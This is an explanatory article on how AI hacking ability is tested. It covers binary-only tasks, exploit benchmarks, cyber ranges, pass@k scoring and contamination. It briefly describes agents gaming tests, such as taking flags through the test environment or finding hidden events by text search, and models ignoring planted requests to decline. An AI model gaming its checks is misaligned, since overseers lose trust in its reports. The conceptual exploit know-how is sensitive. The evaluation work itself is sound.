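# Binary-only targets and cyber ranges in tests of AI hacking ability

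## What is measured when an AI's hacking ability is tested?

A test of an AI's hacking ability gives a model control of a computer in a sealed-off environment, sets it a security goal, such as reading a protected file, and checks whether it reached that goal. The model works as an agent, which means it runs commands with software tools, sees the results and continues over many steps, sometimes for hours, without human help. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that examines new models, has published *Inspect Cyber*, a software package for building such tests. AISI wants better tests because the same skill helps people defend computer systems and attack them.

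Many earlier tests gave the agent the source code of one program or a small puzzle written for the test. By 2026 evaluators had added tests on simulated company networks, physical phones, and programs supplied without source code. These tests differ in what the agent receives and what it must do, so readers need to know both to interpret a score.

### From source code to exploit

A small program that prints name badges for a conference might read a file containing a number for the length of a guest's name, followed by the letters of the name, and copy those letters into a space in memory with room for 32. The programmer writes it as source code, which other programmers can read. The space is named `guest_name`, and the copying step is in a function named `copy_name`, beside which the programmer has commented that no guest has a name longer than 32 letters.

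A compiler then translates the source code into a binary, the form a computer runs and usually the only form customers receive. Compilation removes variable names, types, comments and the layout of the source, as Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CyberBinGym*, a set of 100 test tasks built from real programs. Function names and debugging information may survive in the binary until the makers strip them out. In the stripped binary of the badge program, `copy_name` is a block of instructions at a numbered address that moves bytes from one place in memory to another. Nothing marks the bytes as a name or 32 as a limit. An analyst has to work that out by reverse engineering the binary, which means turning its instructions back into something like source code with a decompiler or watching the program run in a debugger.

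The badge program's flaw is that it doesn't check the length stated in the file. If a file gives its length as 500 letters, the program copies far past the end of the 32-letter space, overwrites whatever lies beyond it and crashes. Such a file is a proof of concept, or PoC. It shows only that the flaw exists and that an outsider's input can reach it. An exploit has to make the program do something useful to the attacker, such as hand over the guest list. Its author must learn what lies beyond the 32 letters and find a way to control the overwrite.

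The gap between triggering a flaw and completing an exploit is large in practice. The strongest agent that Wijayadi and colleagues tested triggered the target flaw in 88 of the 100 tasks and completed an exploit in 20. A headline saying that an AI "cracked" a certain number of programs could refer to either figure.

The flaw in the badge program is a zero-day as long as the program's makers do not know about it. It becomes an N-day once someone discloses it or the makers issue a patch (some researchers write "one-day" for a flaw whose patch has just come out). N-days remain useful to attackers because customers put off updates. Wijayadi and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Almost two months after its disclosure, 3% of the HTTPS sites among the web's million most popular sites were still vulnerable.

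N-days are useful to test builders because the answer is already known. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 patched flaws from 188 software projects and ran each agent's PoC on the program before and after the patch. If the badge makers' patch rejects lengths above 32, the 500-letter file crashes the old version but not the new one, which ties the crash to that flaw. A file that also crashes the new version has triggered something the patch did not fix. Some of the agents' files did this, even on the latest releases, and Wang and colleagues analysed them by hand and identified 15 previously undisclosed flaws.

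A test built on N-days can turn up zero-days by accident. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that this happened again in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was tested on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and found and used two unknown flaws as part of an attack. A task can also change category over time. *FrontierCyber*, a test from the AI evaluation company Irregular, uses real, up-to-date systems, and a task in it that measures discovery becomes an N-day task as soon as the flaw is public.

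### One run from start to finish

CyberBinGym uses a typical setup. Its highest-scoring runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with Codex, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output.

The environment consists of four containers, which are isolated compartments on a computer. One holds tools for reading binaries, and another can run the target and pause it for inspection. A third, the "victim", runs the vulnerable program as a service that the agent can reach over an internal network. The last is a gateway that lets traffic out only to the model's servers and a few libraries of standard software, so the agent cannot look up the flaw on the web. AISI was stricter in Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and turned off internet access for every attempt, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

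The agent receives the vulnerable binary and the patched one, both stripped. It has to submit three things: a file that triggers the flaw, an exploit, and a secret from the victim. Wijayadi and colleagues withhold the source code, any description of the flaw, and the proof of concept they hold. The agent disassembles and runs the binaries, guesses, and tries again, up to a nominal limit of 1,000 calls to the model. Codex used an average of 286 calls, a little over two hours, and $28 per task.

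Other evaluators set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 2.5 million per attempt on a set of 70 narrow tasks in July 2026. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An agent that fails under a small token limit might have succeeded under a larger one.

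The secret on the victim is the flag, a random string in a file that belongs to the administrator account. The target program runs without administrator rights, so an agent that returns the right string has very probably taken control of the program. Flags come from capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which, according to AISI, models must find and exploit weaknesses in target systems to retrieve hidden flags. Many CTFs are puzzles designed to be solvable, but flags also work on real software. Irregular hides one in every challenge, including those on phones and databases. In Zero Energy, the scrambled form of an administrator's password served the same purpose.

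An automatic scorer then runs the submitted PoC on hidden copies of both versions, which contain built-in detectors for memory errors. It separately compares the submitted flag with the real one. Wijayadi and colleagues also read the logs by hand and rejected matching flags that an agent had obtained another way, such as by reaching into the test environment or using a command feature that the target already had.

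Before any of this, testers should confirm that the task has a solution, a check that AISI built into its package. Wijayadi and colleagues replayed the known PoCs on their rebuilt programs, kept the 604 pairs of binaries that behaved as expected and chose their 100 tasks from those. This shows that an input can trigger each flaw, but not that a working exploit exists, so some of the 78 tasks that no agent exploited may not be exploitable.

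### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The same agent can fail a task in one run and solve it in the next, because its steps are partly random and an early wrong guess can use up the whole budget. Evaluators therefore repeat runs and often report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts.

Suppose an agent makes three recorded runs at the badge program and only the second succeeds. For k = 1 there are three ways to pick a single run, one of which is the success, so the task counts 1/3. For k = 2 there are three possible pairs (first and second, first and third, second and third). Two of them contain the success, and the task counts 2/3. For k = 3 there is only the full set, and the task counts 1. In general, with n recorded runs of which c succeed,

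pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k runs contains only failures. The score for the test is the average over all tasks.

Wijayadi and colleagues applied this method to three Codex runs on each of 20 tasks. The exploit rate was 11.7% for one attempt, 20.0% for two and 25.0% for three, while the average cost per task rose from $36 to $107. These figures imply that seven of the 60 runs succeeded, and that the agent solved two tasks twice, three tasks once and the other 15 never. The agent therefore exploited 25% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but failed in about nine out of ten individual runs.

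An attacker who can retry unnoticed on a private copy of the program needs to succeed only once, so the share of challenges solved at least once is the relevant measure. The average success rate matters more when a first failure would raise an alarm. Published results mix the two measures. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 single, well-defined challenges "at least once" and had an average success rate of 59% on longer attack scenarios. Part of that gap may come from the different ways of counting.

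### Four choices that define a test

Every such test rests on four decisions by its builders.

Tests differ in how much information they give the agent. The main version of CyberGym provides the source code and a short description of the flaw, and easier versions add the record of a crash or the patch. CyberBinGym provides only binaries. In its most demanding setting, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides only a single web or network address, and the agent must find out for itself what is running there.

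Tests differ in how much the AI must attack. The target can be one program or a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines on which attacks can be run safely and repeated. Liu and colleagues built eight ranges with 156 internal machines in all, and modelled the task on a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network to find its weaknesses. The attacker first looks for exposed services, then breaks into one, usually a website, and from there gains higher privileges and moves from machine to machine.

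Tests of hacking ability differ in whether the builders planted a route to the goal. AISI deliberately built one into The Last Ones, an earlier range. Zero Energy has no planted route, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out. Tests that use old flaws fall in between, since the original programmers introduced the flaw by accident, but the evaluators chose that version of the software because it contains the flaw. A test without a planted route is more realistic but harder to score. When the flaw is planted or documented, the builders know roughly how difficult the task is, whereas Irregular has to estimate the difficulty in advance and correct the estimate after the runs.

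Tests differ in whether anything defends the target. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. Some of the ranges by Liu and colleagues contain honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to expose intruders.

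| Test | What the agent is given | What it must attack | Path | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (main version) | Source code and a description of the flaw | One program | Known old flaw | Nothing responds |
| CyberBinGym | Two stripped binaries | One program | Known old flaw, no known route to the flag | Nothing responds; a side test adds hardening |
| The Last Ones | A foothold inside the network | A small company network | Planted | None active |
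| Zero Energy | Network access, no login | A hardened company network | Open | Automated protection, no responders |
| FrontierCyber (one phone task) | The rights of an ordinary app | One physical phone | Open | The phone's own protections |

Binary-only tests and cyber ranges add different kinds of difficulty to the older tests. A binary-only test withholds information without changing the size of the target, so the agent has to reconstruct what the programmer knew before it can look for the mistake. A range enlarges the target. Each step may be routine for a professional, but the agent has to get through all of them. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. An agent that managed each step 95% of the time and could never retry would finish fewer than one run in five. Real agents do retry, but AISI's first results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview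 show the same pattern. The model completed 22 steps on average and the whole range in three of ten attempts.

These tests differ in what makes a task hard, and a larger target does not guarantee a lower score. In AgentCyberRange, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of the tasks on internal networks but only 16.1% of those on single websites. On the website tasks, the agent had to find flaws that nobody had pointed out to it, and its success rate rose to 33.0% when it was given more concrete hints.

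### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

Developers train their models to decline many hacking requests, and add monitoring to catch misuse. These safeguards interfere with tests of ability, because a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini does well on other measures of programming but did poorly on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues found in the logs that it repeatedly asked the user for confirmation instead of acting, which they attributed to its safety training.

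Evaluators who want to know what a model can do test a version with fewer restrictions. Wijayadi and colleagues ran their main experiments through developers' trusted-access programmes with safeguards disabled, and AISI did the same for Zero Energy. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* says AISI does this to learn what a system might do in the wrong hands. The resulting scores do not describe the product the public uses, as AISI warns alongside its Zero Energy results. OpenAI likewise notes that its GPT-6 Astra figures come from a special form of access, not the default configuration.

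A score measured without safeguards is also not an upper limit on what the model could achieve. According to Help Net Security, AISI expects that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve the Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

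## Why are tests that supply the source code no longer enough?

Evaluators have four complaints about tests that give an agent the source code of one program. The best models score so high that their results no longer show which is better. Descriptions of the flaws may have been in the models' training data. A real intrusion involves more than exploiting one flaw in one program. And many attackers don't have the source code. Only the last complaint is about source code itself. Evaluators can address the other three with harder tasks, newer flaws or larger targets while still supplying the code, and several have done so.

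### Rising scores

CyberGym, in which agents trigger old flaws in open-source programs, became too easy for the best models in about a year. Wang and colleagues built its tasks on codebases that can run to thousands of files, and when it appeared in 2025 the best agents reproduced at most about a fifth of the flaws. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. A month later, Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the developer's report on its tests of the model, because the benchmark was saturated, meaning that the best models reach maximum or near-maximum scores. OpenAI has retired two older tests for the same reason: its internal CTF puzzles and CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications.

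Models with scores this close can still differ in ability. The research group Epoch AI points out that many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were nearly saturated. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but the scores barely showed it until harder tests came out.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), one of the harder tests, uses 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, the agent gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch, and the program before and after patching. It then has to get as far as it can towards a full exploit. The test divides this process into 16 "capability flags", which are graded steps rather than the hidden strings of a CTF.

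| Tier | Number of flags | What the agent has to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input reaches the code that the patch changed |
| 4 | 3 | It triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the old version but not the new one |
| 3 | 4 | It can control memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area that holds a web page's data |
| 2 | 5 | It can find, read or change memory outside the sandbox |
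| 1 | 2 | It takes control of the program and runs code of its own |

To check that an agent can read memory inside the sandbox, an automated grader puts a random number there, runs the agent's code and compares its answer with the number. The grader repeats this with the memory arranged differently, so an agent that merely reuses an address from an earlier run fails.

In May 2026 Lee and Brumley found that eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ever ran its own code, on one flaw and with OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had scored 100% by 1 September, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In less than four months, the test had become too easy to measure further progress in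 the strongest models.

Astra's score of 100% means that it ran code in at least one of five attempts at every flaw, but it doesn't show how often Astra failed. OpenAI pooled the five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt ran code, the flaw counted in full; otherwise it counted as the number of different flags shown across all five, divided by 16. Scores can still rise on stricter measures. Claude Mythos 5.1 completed an exploit in 222 of 410 runs, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and Epoch AI charts the average share of flags per run instead of the pooled share. The tiers also remain useful for weaker agents. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a paper from November, uses them to count the runs that get beyond V8's sandbox.

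David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells automated attack testing, told Axios for its article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his firm had found public tests "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. That was a fair complaint about the tests of the time, but ExploitBench came out a few months later with source code included, and most public models could not finish one exploit in it.

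### Flaws the model already knows

A second problem with old flaws is contamination. The model may have seen the flaw, or a working exploit for it, in its training data. OpenAI found a case of this during its ExploitBench runs. Astra received the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different published flaw, CVE-2024-0517, sketched an exploit for that one and got its own code to run. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that exposure to historical flaws may have inflated the 100% result.

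One run cannot show how many of the 41 results depended on memory, and the same flaw, CVE-2023-6702, provides evidence that models also do original work. Months earlier, Mythos Preview had exploited it by a route that Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote ExploitBench, had once discussed privately with another specialist and dismissed as too complex. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes a comment in which Lee wrote that there was no public information on the technique. The model's exploit worked almost every time, while the published ones worked only some of the time. A score on old flaws mixes this kind of work with recall, and separating the two requires reading the logs.

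Cutting an agent's internet access prevents it from looking up answers during the test, but it can still recall answers from its training data. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, reports CyberGym runs with the network switched off, so this limitation applies to them.

Citing "contamination concerns", OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's very low score to a cap of 300 steps per attempt, and with fewer limits Sol reached 11.5%.

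The fall from 100% to 39.0% does not show how large the contamination was, because too much else changed. The older score pools five attempts and gives partial credit. The new score must be some kind of average over repeated attempts, because a simple count of solved flaws out of 20 would give a multiple of 5%. The new tasks also involve official releases of Chrome as well as V8. OpenAI warns that 100% may be out of reach, because some of the new flaws may not let an attacker run code under the test's rules. To isolate the effect of memory, OpenAI would have to score the old flaws in the new way.

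The new set gives a more convincing comparison between models. Astra's score is more than three times Sol's, even when Sol runs with fewer limits, and neither model had published answers to learn from for these flaws. Astra also found and used two unknown flaws along the way, which suggests that it was not just relying on recall, since nobody had described them before.

Tests built on recent flaws go out of date as newer models are trained on data that includes those flaws. The training data of Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026, so it may already include the oldest flaws in OpenAI's set, and the training data of later models could include all 20. Evaluators have to keep replacing the flaws or keep the tasks private. Withholding the source code is a poor substitute. It makes a known flaw harder to recognise, but a model that has memorised a flaw in V8 can still try it on a V8 binary.

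### Source-based tests that are still hard

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence that a test can supply source code and still separate the strongest models. It uses the same kind of flaw as CyberGym, but the agent starts with the crash it would have to produce in CyberGym. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn that input into an exploit that runs code and retrieves a flag, and it gets no partial credit. The current version has 869 challenges: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

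To pass, an agent must retrieve the flag by exploiting the intended flaw. A second AI agent reads the whole log and decides whether it did. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags in the original set of 898 challenges, with two hours per task, but only 157 of them counted. The judge should also reject an exploit like the one Astra built from a remembered flaw. The judge is the weak point, because in Anthropic's own runs it was the same model as the one under test. The test's builders had, however, checked the method against logs that experts had reviewed.

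The builders can also switch common protections on and off, such as the random placement of a program in memory. They ran their main comparison with the protections off. GPT-5.5 came second with 120 successes, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in the year, had 15. Turning the protections on cut the success rates substantially, but not to zero.

The latest scores on these tests are still far apart:

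| Model | ExploitBench | OpenAI's 20 newer V8 flaws | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 30.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | – | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | – | 22.0% |

The ExploitGym column comes from OpenAI, and small gaps between models in it mean little. OpenAI ran its own two models without the usual six-hour limit, though it found this made little difference. The ExploitBench scores are also not fully comparable, because Anthropic pooled three attempts per flaw and OpenAI pooled five. Still, Astra fails on more than half of ExploitGym, about 500 challenges, and leads the next model by 12 points.

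Evaluators can make a source-based test harder still by not telling the agent where the flaw is. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench gives the agent the source code of 22 pieces of software, such as programs that read particular file formats, and hides a flag behind each. All but one of the flaws were unknown to the software's makers, which almost entirely rules out solving the tasks from memory. Astra solved 10 of the 22 and Sol solved one. Anthropic runs a similar test with about 830 entry points into open-source projects, where the agent has to find a flaw in a fully patched program and exploit it as far as it can. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each found a flaw on nearly 80% of the targets, but Mythos 5.1 gained full control of the program's execution on only 17, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four.

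So neither saturation nor contamination is a reason to withhold the source code. Providing only the binary makes tasks harder, but so does asking for a full exploit, and an evaluator who only wants lower scores has simpler options.

### From one flaw to a whole intrusion

All of these tests specify which program the agent should attack, so none measures how well it chooses targets or recovers when a plan fails. Irregular built CyScenarioBench to measure both. Its scenarios draw on real incidents and take place in simulated networks, with simulated employees, some more careful than others, and monitoring that responds to the attacker. Anthropic, which uses nine of the scenarios, lists the failures that appear only in long runs: the agent loses track of what it was doing, takes the wrong branch, or keeps working on a plan that makes no progress.

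Irregular's results for Astra suggest that being good at individual hacking skills isn't enough to carry out a long attack. Astra averaged 59% on the long attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench. On Irregular's short challenges, according to OpenAI, it averaged 100% both in finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks. Poor planning may explain the gap, but so may poor stealth, because Astra averaged only 52% on the short evasion challenges and the longer scenarios include monitoring. The scores alone don't show which of the two held it back.

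A comparison between two Anthropic models is a stronger reason for separate tests. Mythos 5 is clearly better than Opus 5 at writing exploits. In a test on 50 groups of crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 runs, and Opus 5 did so in 131. Yet AISI, which tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges, judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks, which their exploit results would not have suggested.

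The likely reason is that AISI's ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which let an agent get a long way without writing a difficult exploit. Other long tests do separate the two models. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5 completed 47.0% and Opus 5 completed 33.7%. Ranges and exploit tests measure overlapping but different abilities, so a developer that ran only one kind would miss some of them.

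This argument supports using larger targets, whether or not they come with source code. A range whose machines ran open-source software would still test planning, even if the agent could read every line. In the Axios interview, Slater makes a related request for tests that resemble real production systems and record how much effort and money an attack takes. A pass or fail result on one program does not provide that record.

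### Software whose source is not public

Withholding the source code makes sense when a test is meant to imitate an attacker who doesn't have it. Outsiders looking for flaws in a commercial product are usually in this position.

Anthropic's rules for its own models follow this distinction. Since July 2026, Claude Opus 5 has helped any user look for flaws in source code, while safety filters block the same search in compiled binaries. Anthropic explains in the system card that searching binaries "is more commonly an offensive technique", whereas finding bugs in source code is a normal part of writing secure software. Most people who have the source code can also fix it. The company kept the rule in September for Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1. On a later help page, Anthropic tells all users that they may look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but warns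 that work such as malware analysis may trigger the filters. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.

Anthropic offers no figures on how often attackers and defenders each work on binaries, so the rule rests on the company's judgement. The rule also has a drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, because defenders take binaries apart too. They do so to study malware, which rarely comes with its source code, or to check a product they have bought.

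Much of the most important software is open source, which is a good argument for tests that supply the code. V8 runs in Chrome, Edge and every other browser based on Chromium, on billions of devices, and its code is public, as is that of the Linux kernel and the encryption library OpenSSL. Attackers on these targets have the same code as the defenders, and often the patch too. ExploitBench is the realistic test for these targets, and a test that hid the code would make the attacker's job look harder than it is. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of the kind ExploitBench uses, even after the flaw is public.

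Source-based tests also involve low-level work. An exploit depends on how a compiled program arranges its memory while it runs, which the source code does not fully determine. Partly for this reason, Wang, Schiller and colleagues give the agent both the binary and the source, and the agent must reason about both to do well. Some of that skill should carry over to programs supplied without source code.

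Source-based tests can't measure how much of an agent's skill carries over to binaries, because the agent always has the code to fall back on. Anthropic blocks flaw-finding in binaries as the riskier activity, but its card for Opus 5 presents none of its five ability tests as a test of that skill. OpenAI added such a test to its card for Astra in September. SRE-Bench gives the agent binaries from 19 programs and asks it to work out what they do. Its builders wrote the programs privately, which also deals with contamination.

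## How well do agents understand a program from its binary alone?

Attackers and defenders often have only the binary of a program. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists 1,635 flaws that attackers have exploited. Of these, 46.5% are in products from companies that do not release source code, according to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the leaderboard page for the test that OpenAI added to its Astra card. Defenders also face about 732,000 new malware samples a day.

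### What compilation and stripping remove

Suppose the conference that prints the name badges also has a program that works out ticket prices. Guests under 12 get in free, members pay half, and everyone else pays $40. The left column shows this rule as source code, and the right column shows what a decompiler might return from the stripped binary.

| Source code | Possible decompiler output |
|---|---|
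| `/* Children get in free. */` | |
| `int ticket_price(struct guest *g) {` | `int FUN_00101149(long param_1) {` |
| `if (g->age < 12) return 0;` | `if (*(int *)(param_1 + 0x20) < 0xc) return 0;` |
| `if (g->is_member) return FULL_PRICE / 2;` | `if (*(char *)(param_1 + 0x24) != 0) return 0x14;` |
| `return FULL_PRICE;` | `return 0x28;` |
| `}` | `}` |

As in the badge program, the comment and the names are gone, and `FUN_00101149` is a label that the decompiler makes from the function's address. An unstripped binary would have kept the name `ticket_price`. In the source, a guest is a record with a name, an age and a membership mark. In the binary, the age is the value stored 32 bytes from the start of the record (`0x20` is 32 in base 16), just after the space for the name. The formula for the half price is also gone, because the compiler did the division in advance and stored the answer,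 20 (`0x14`).

Longer programs also lose their structure when compiled. According to *We hid backdoors in ~40MB binaries* (2026), the software company Quesma's account of its own test, compilers optimise for speed by copying short functions into the places that use them, writing out loops as repeated blocks and changing the order of instructions.

An analyst usually starts with a disassembler, which translates the bytes into the processor's instructions, such as "compare this value with 12". That step is straightforward. A decompiler then tries to group the instructions into conditions, loops and functions, which is much harder. Finally, the analyst can run the program under a debugger, which pauses it and shows the contents of its memory. Entering one guest aged 11 and another aged 12 would show the price jump from zero and confirm that 12 is an age. Agents in these tests do the same with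 Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency; radare2, a free disassembler; and the debugger GDB.

### Why the recovered code can be wrong

A decompiler has to guess whatever the binary leaves out. In the ticket program, it must guess that one field is a whole number and the other a yes-or-no value, and a wrong guess can carry over into every function that uses the record. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026), a test built on small practice programs, therefore instructs agents to treat decompiler output as a hypothesis.

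Free tools also work poorly on programs written in some languages. When Quesma tested Caddy, a web server written in Go, the free tool Ghidra took 40 minutes to load the 50 MB binary and returned incorrect data, while the commercial decompiler IDA Pro produced usable code after five minutes. Quesma left Go programs out of its test so that the results would reflect the agents' ability rather than the quality of their tools.

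Developers can deliberately make a program harder to understand by adding anti-analysis protection, which hinders inspection without changing what the program does. For example, the protection may keep the code encrypted until it runs. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) built 44 such techniques, many modelled on commercial products, in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, which introduced SRE-Bench.

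Spence and colleagues encrypted their protected programs in small blocks, each with its own key. They made the keys depend on the result of a check for a debugger, because an analyst can delete a check that only makes the program quit. If the check finds a debugger, the key is wrong and the program fails later, with no sign of which defence caused the failure. Some versions decrypt a block only when the program reaches it, so a snapshot of memory captures only a small part of the code.

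Spence and colleagues also tried to deter AI agents by planting notices with a request to decline the work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the notices in a single reasoning step. In one configuration, the notice helped the agent find the protected code, and the builders switched the feature off.

### Small programs with an answer a computer can check

A fluent explanation of a program can be wrong, so most of these tests grade something a computer can verify. In CrackMeBench, the agent must produce an input that the program accepts, such as a password. For some programs, it must write a script that turns a username into the right serial number, and the grader tries the script on usernames the agent has not seen.

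David and Gervais generated 12 programs of 17 to 54 lines each and added eight public practice programs. Agents had five minutes per program. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 generated programs, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, solved five. They solved three, two and one of the eight public programs, respectively. Solutions to such exercises often circulate online, and any that appeared in the training data should have raised these scores. The lower scores therefore probably had more to do with the public programs' extra complexity and the short time limit. In the logs, some agents found the right part of the program but kept exploring until time ran out.

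The pass@3 figures in CrackMeBench refer to three answers within one run, rather than the usual three separate runs. They are identical to the pass@1 figures, so no agent recovered from a wrong first answer.

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on programs that encrypt data. Its 432 challenges cover every combination of 48 encryption methods, three insecure ways of handling the key and three difficulty levels. Each program encrypts the user's input and compares the result with a stored one. The agent gets the binary and Ghidra's output, and can earn 25 points for each of four tasks: naming the encryption method, recovering the key, rewriting the encryption in Python and finding the input that the program accepts.

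GPT-5.4 did best, scoring 64 points out of 100 and finding the correct input for 59% of the challenges, counting the best of three attempts. Scores fell when Chen and colleagues turned on the compiler's optimisations, which mainly made keys harder to trace, and fell again when they disguised the fixed tables of numbers that identify many encryption methods. A standard scanning tool recognised 20 of the 48 methods before the tables were disguised and one afterwards. Models often defaulted to a familiar answer. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly named AES, the most widely used method, 306 times. In failed runs, agents also tended to get stuck in long, repetitive debugger sessions.

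Three human experts scored 92 points, compared with 64 for GPT-5.4. The experts worked only on the hardest of the three levels, while GPT-5.4's score is an average over all three, so the experts' lead on the same programs was larger than 28 points. The experts had some advantages, since they had two hours per program and could look things up online, whereas the agents had at most 30 rounds of commands. Running GPT-5.4 in Codex, which is better agent software, raised its average score on a single attempt at the 48 hardest challenges from 33 to 45.

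Chen and colleagues say they rewrote all 48 methods by hand to limit contamination. Spence and colleagues dispute how much this helped, and count 39 of the 48 programs as slight modifications of open-source projects. The methods are public in any case, so part of the score measures whether a model recognises them. Both sets of results date from spring 2026, before GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Larger programs that no model has seen

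The programs in CREBench average about 500 lines. Spence and colleagues wanted targets closer to real software that no model could recognise, and spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, with an average of 16,900 lines each. The programs belong to five groups:

| Kind of program | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Network protocol | Write a client that gets through a series of stages with a live server |
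| File format | Write a decoder that restores six archives exactly, given only the program that compresses them |
| Game | Find moves that trigger six hidden events in a 20-floor dungeon game |
| Malware | Write a clean-up tool that removes the effects of a harmless imitation and spares the user's data |
| Firmware | Take control of an emulated chip, step by step |

The first four groups each have four programs, one each in C, C++, Rust and Go, and the firmware group has three. Spence and colleagues compiled each of the 16 non-firmware programs in 16 ways, eight with protection and eight without, and each firmware program in two ways, which produced 262 binaries. Each binary has six objectives, making 1,572 graded tasks, and an agent fully solves a binary only if it meets all six.

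During development, the builders let agents look for shortcuts. One agent found a hidden event in the game by searching for readable text, because an early version still contained the event's internal name. The builders removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

A comparison of three compression programs also tested whether size and secrecy were worth the effort. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all eight versions of a new 1,100-line program, for $1.60 or less per version. They also solved all eight versions of the public program gzip with about 200 lines changed, in around ten minutes each. On the full-size private program, Sol solved seven versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, and each attempt took over an hour and a half. Size clearly matters, but the evidence on secrecy is weaker because the private program combines more compression methods than gzip does and would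 be harder to analyse even if its code were public.

### From 31.5% to 99.2%

GPT-5.6 Sol did best in the paper's first results, meeting 61.4% of the objectives and fully solving 31.5% of the binaries. About a month after the paper appeared, Astra fully solved 99.2% of the binaries at pass@4, compared with 68.7% for Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra also used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol.

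Much of the rise from 31.5% to 99.2% comes from different test conditions. The 31.5% figure is for one attempt with the public safeguards on, a limit of 500 steps and simple agent software. Without safeguards or budget limits, and with OpenAI's own software, Sol solved 55.8% on a single attempt and 68.7% in at least one of four attempts. The fairest comparison of the models is therefore their single-attempt rates under the same conditions, which were 55.8% for Sol and 88.0% for Astra.

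Spence and colleagues also give results by language and type of program for these unrestricted runs. Averaged over the four languages, the single-attempt rates are:

| Model | Network protocols | File formats | Games | Malware | All 262 binaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.5% | 99.6% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.8% | 99.6% | 53.5% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 20.3% | 55.8% |
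| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 99.6% | 5.1% | 8.2% | 53.9% |

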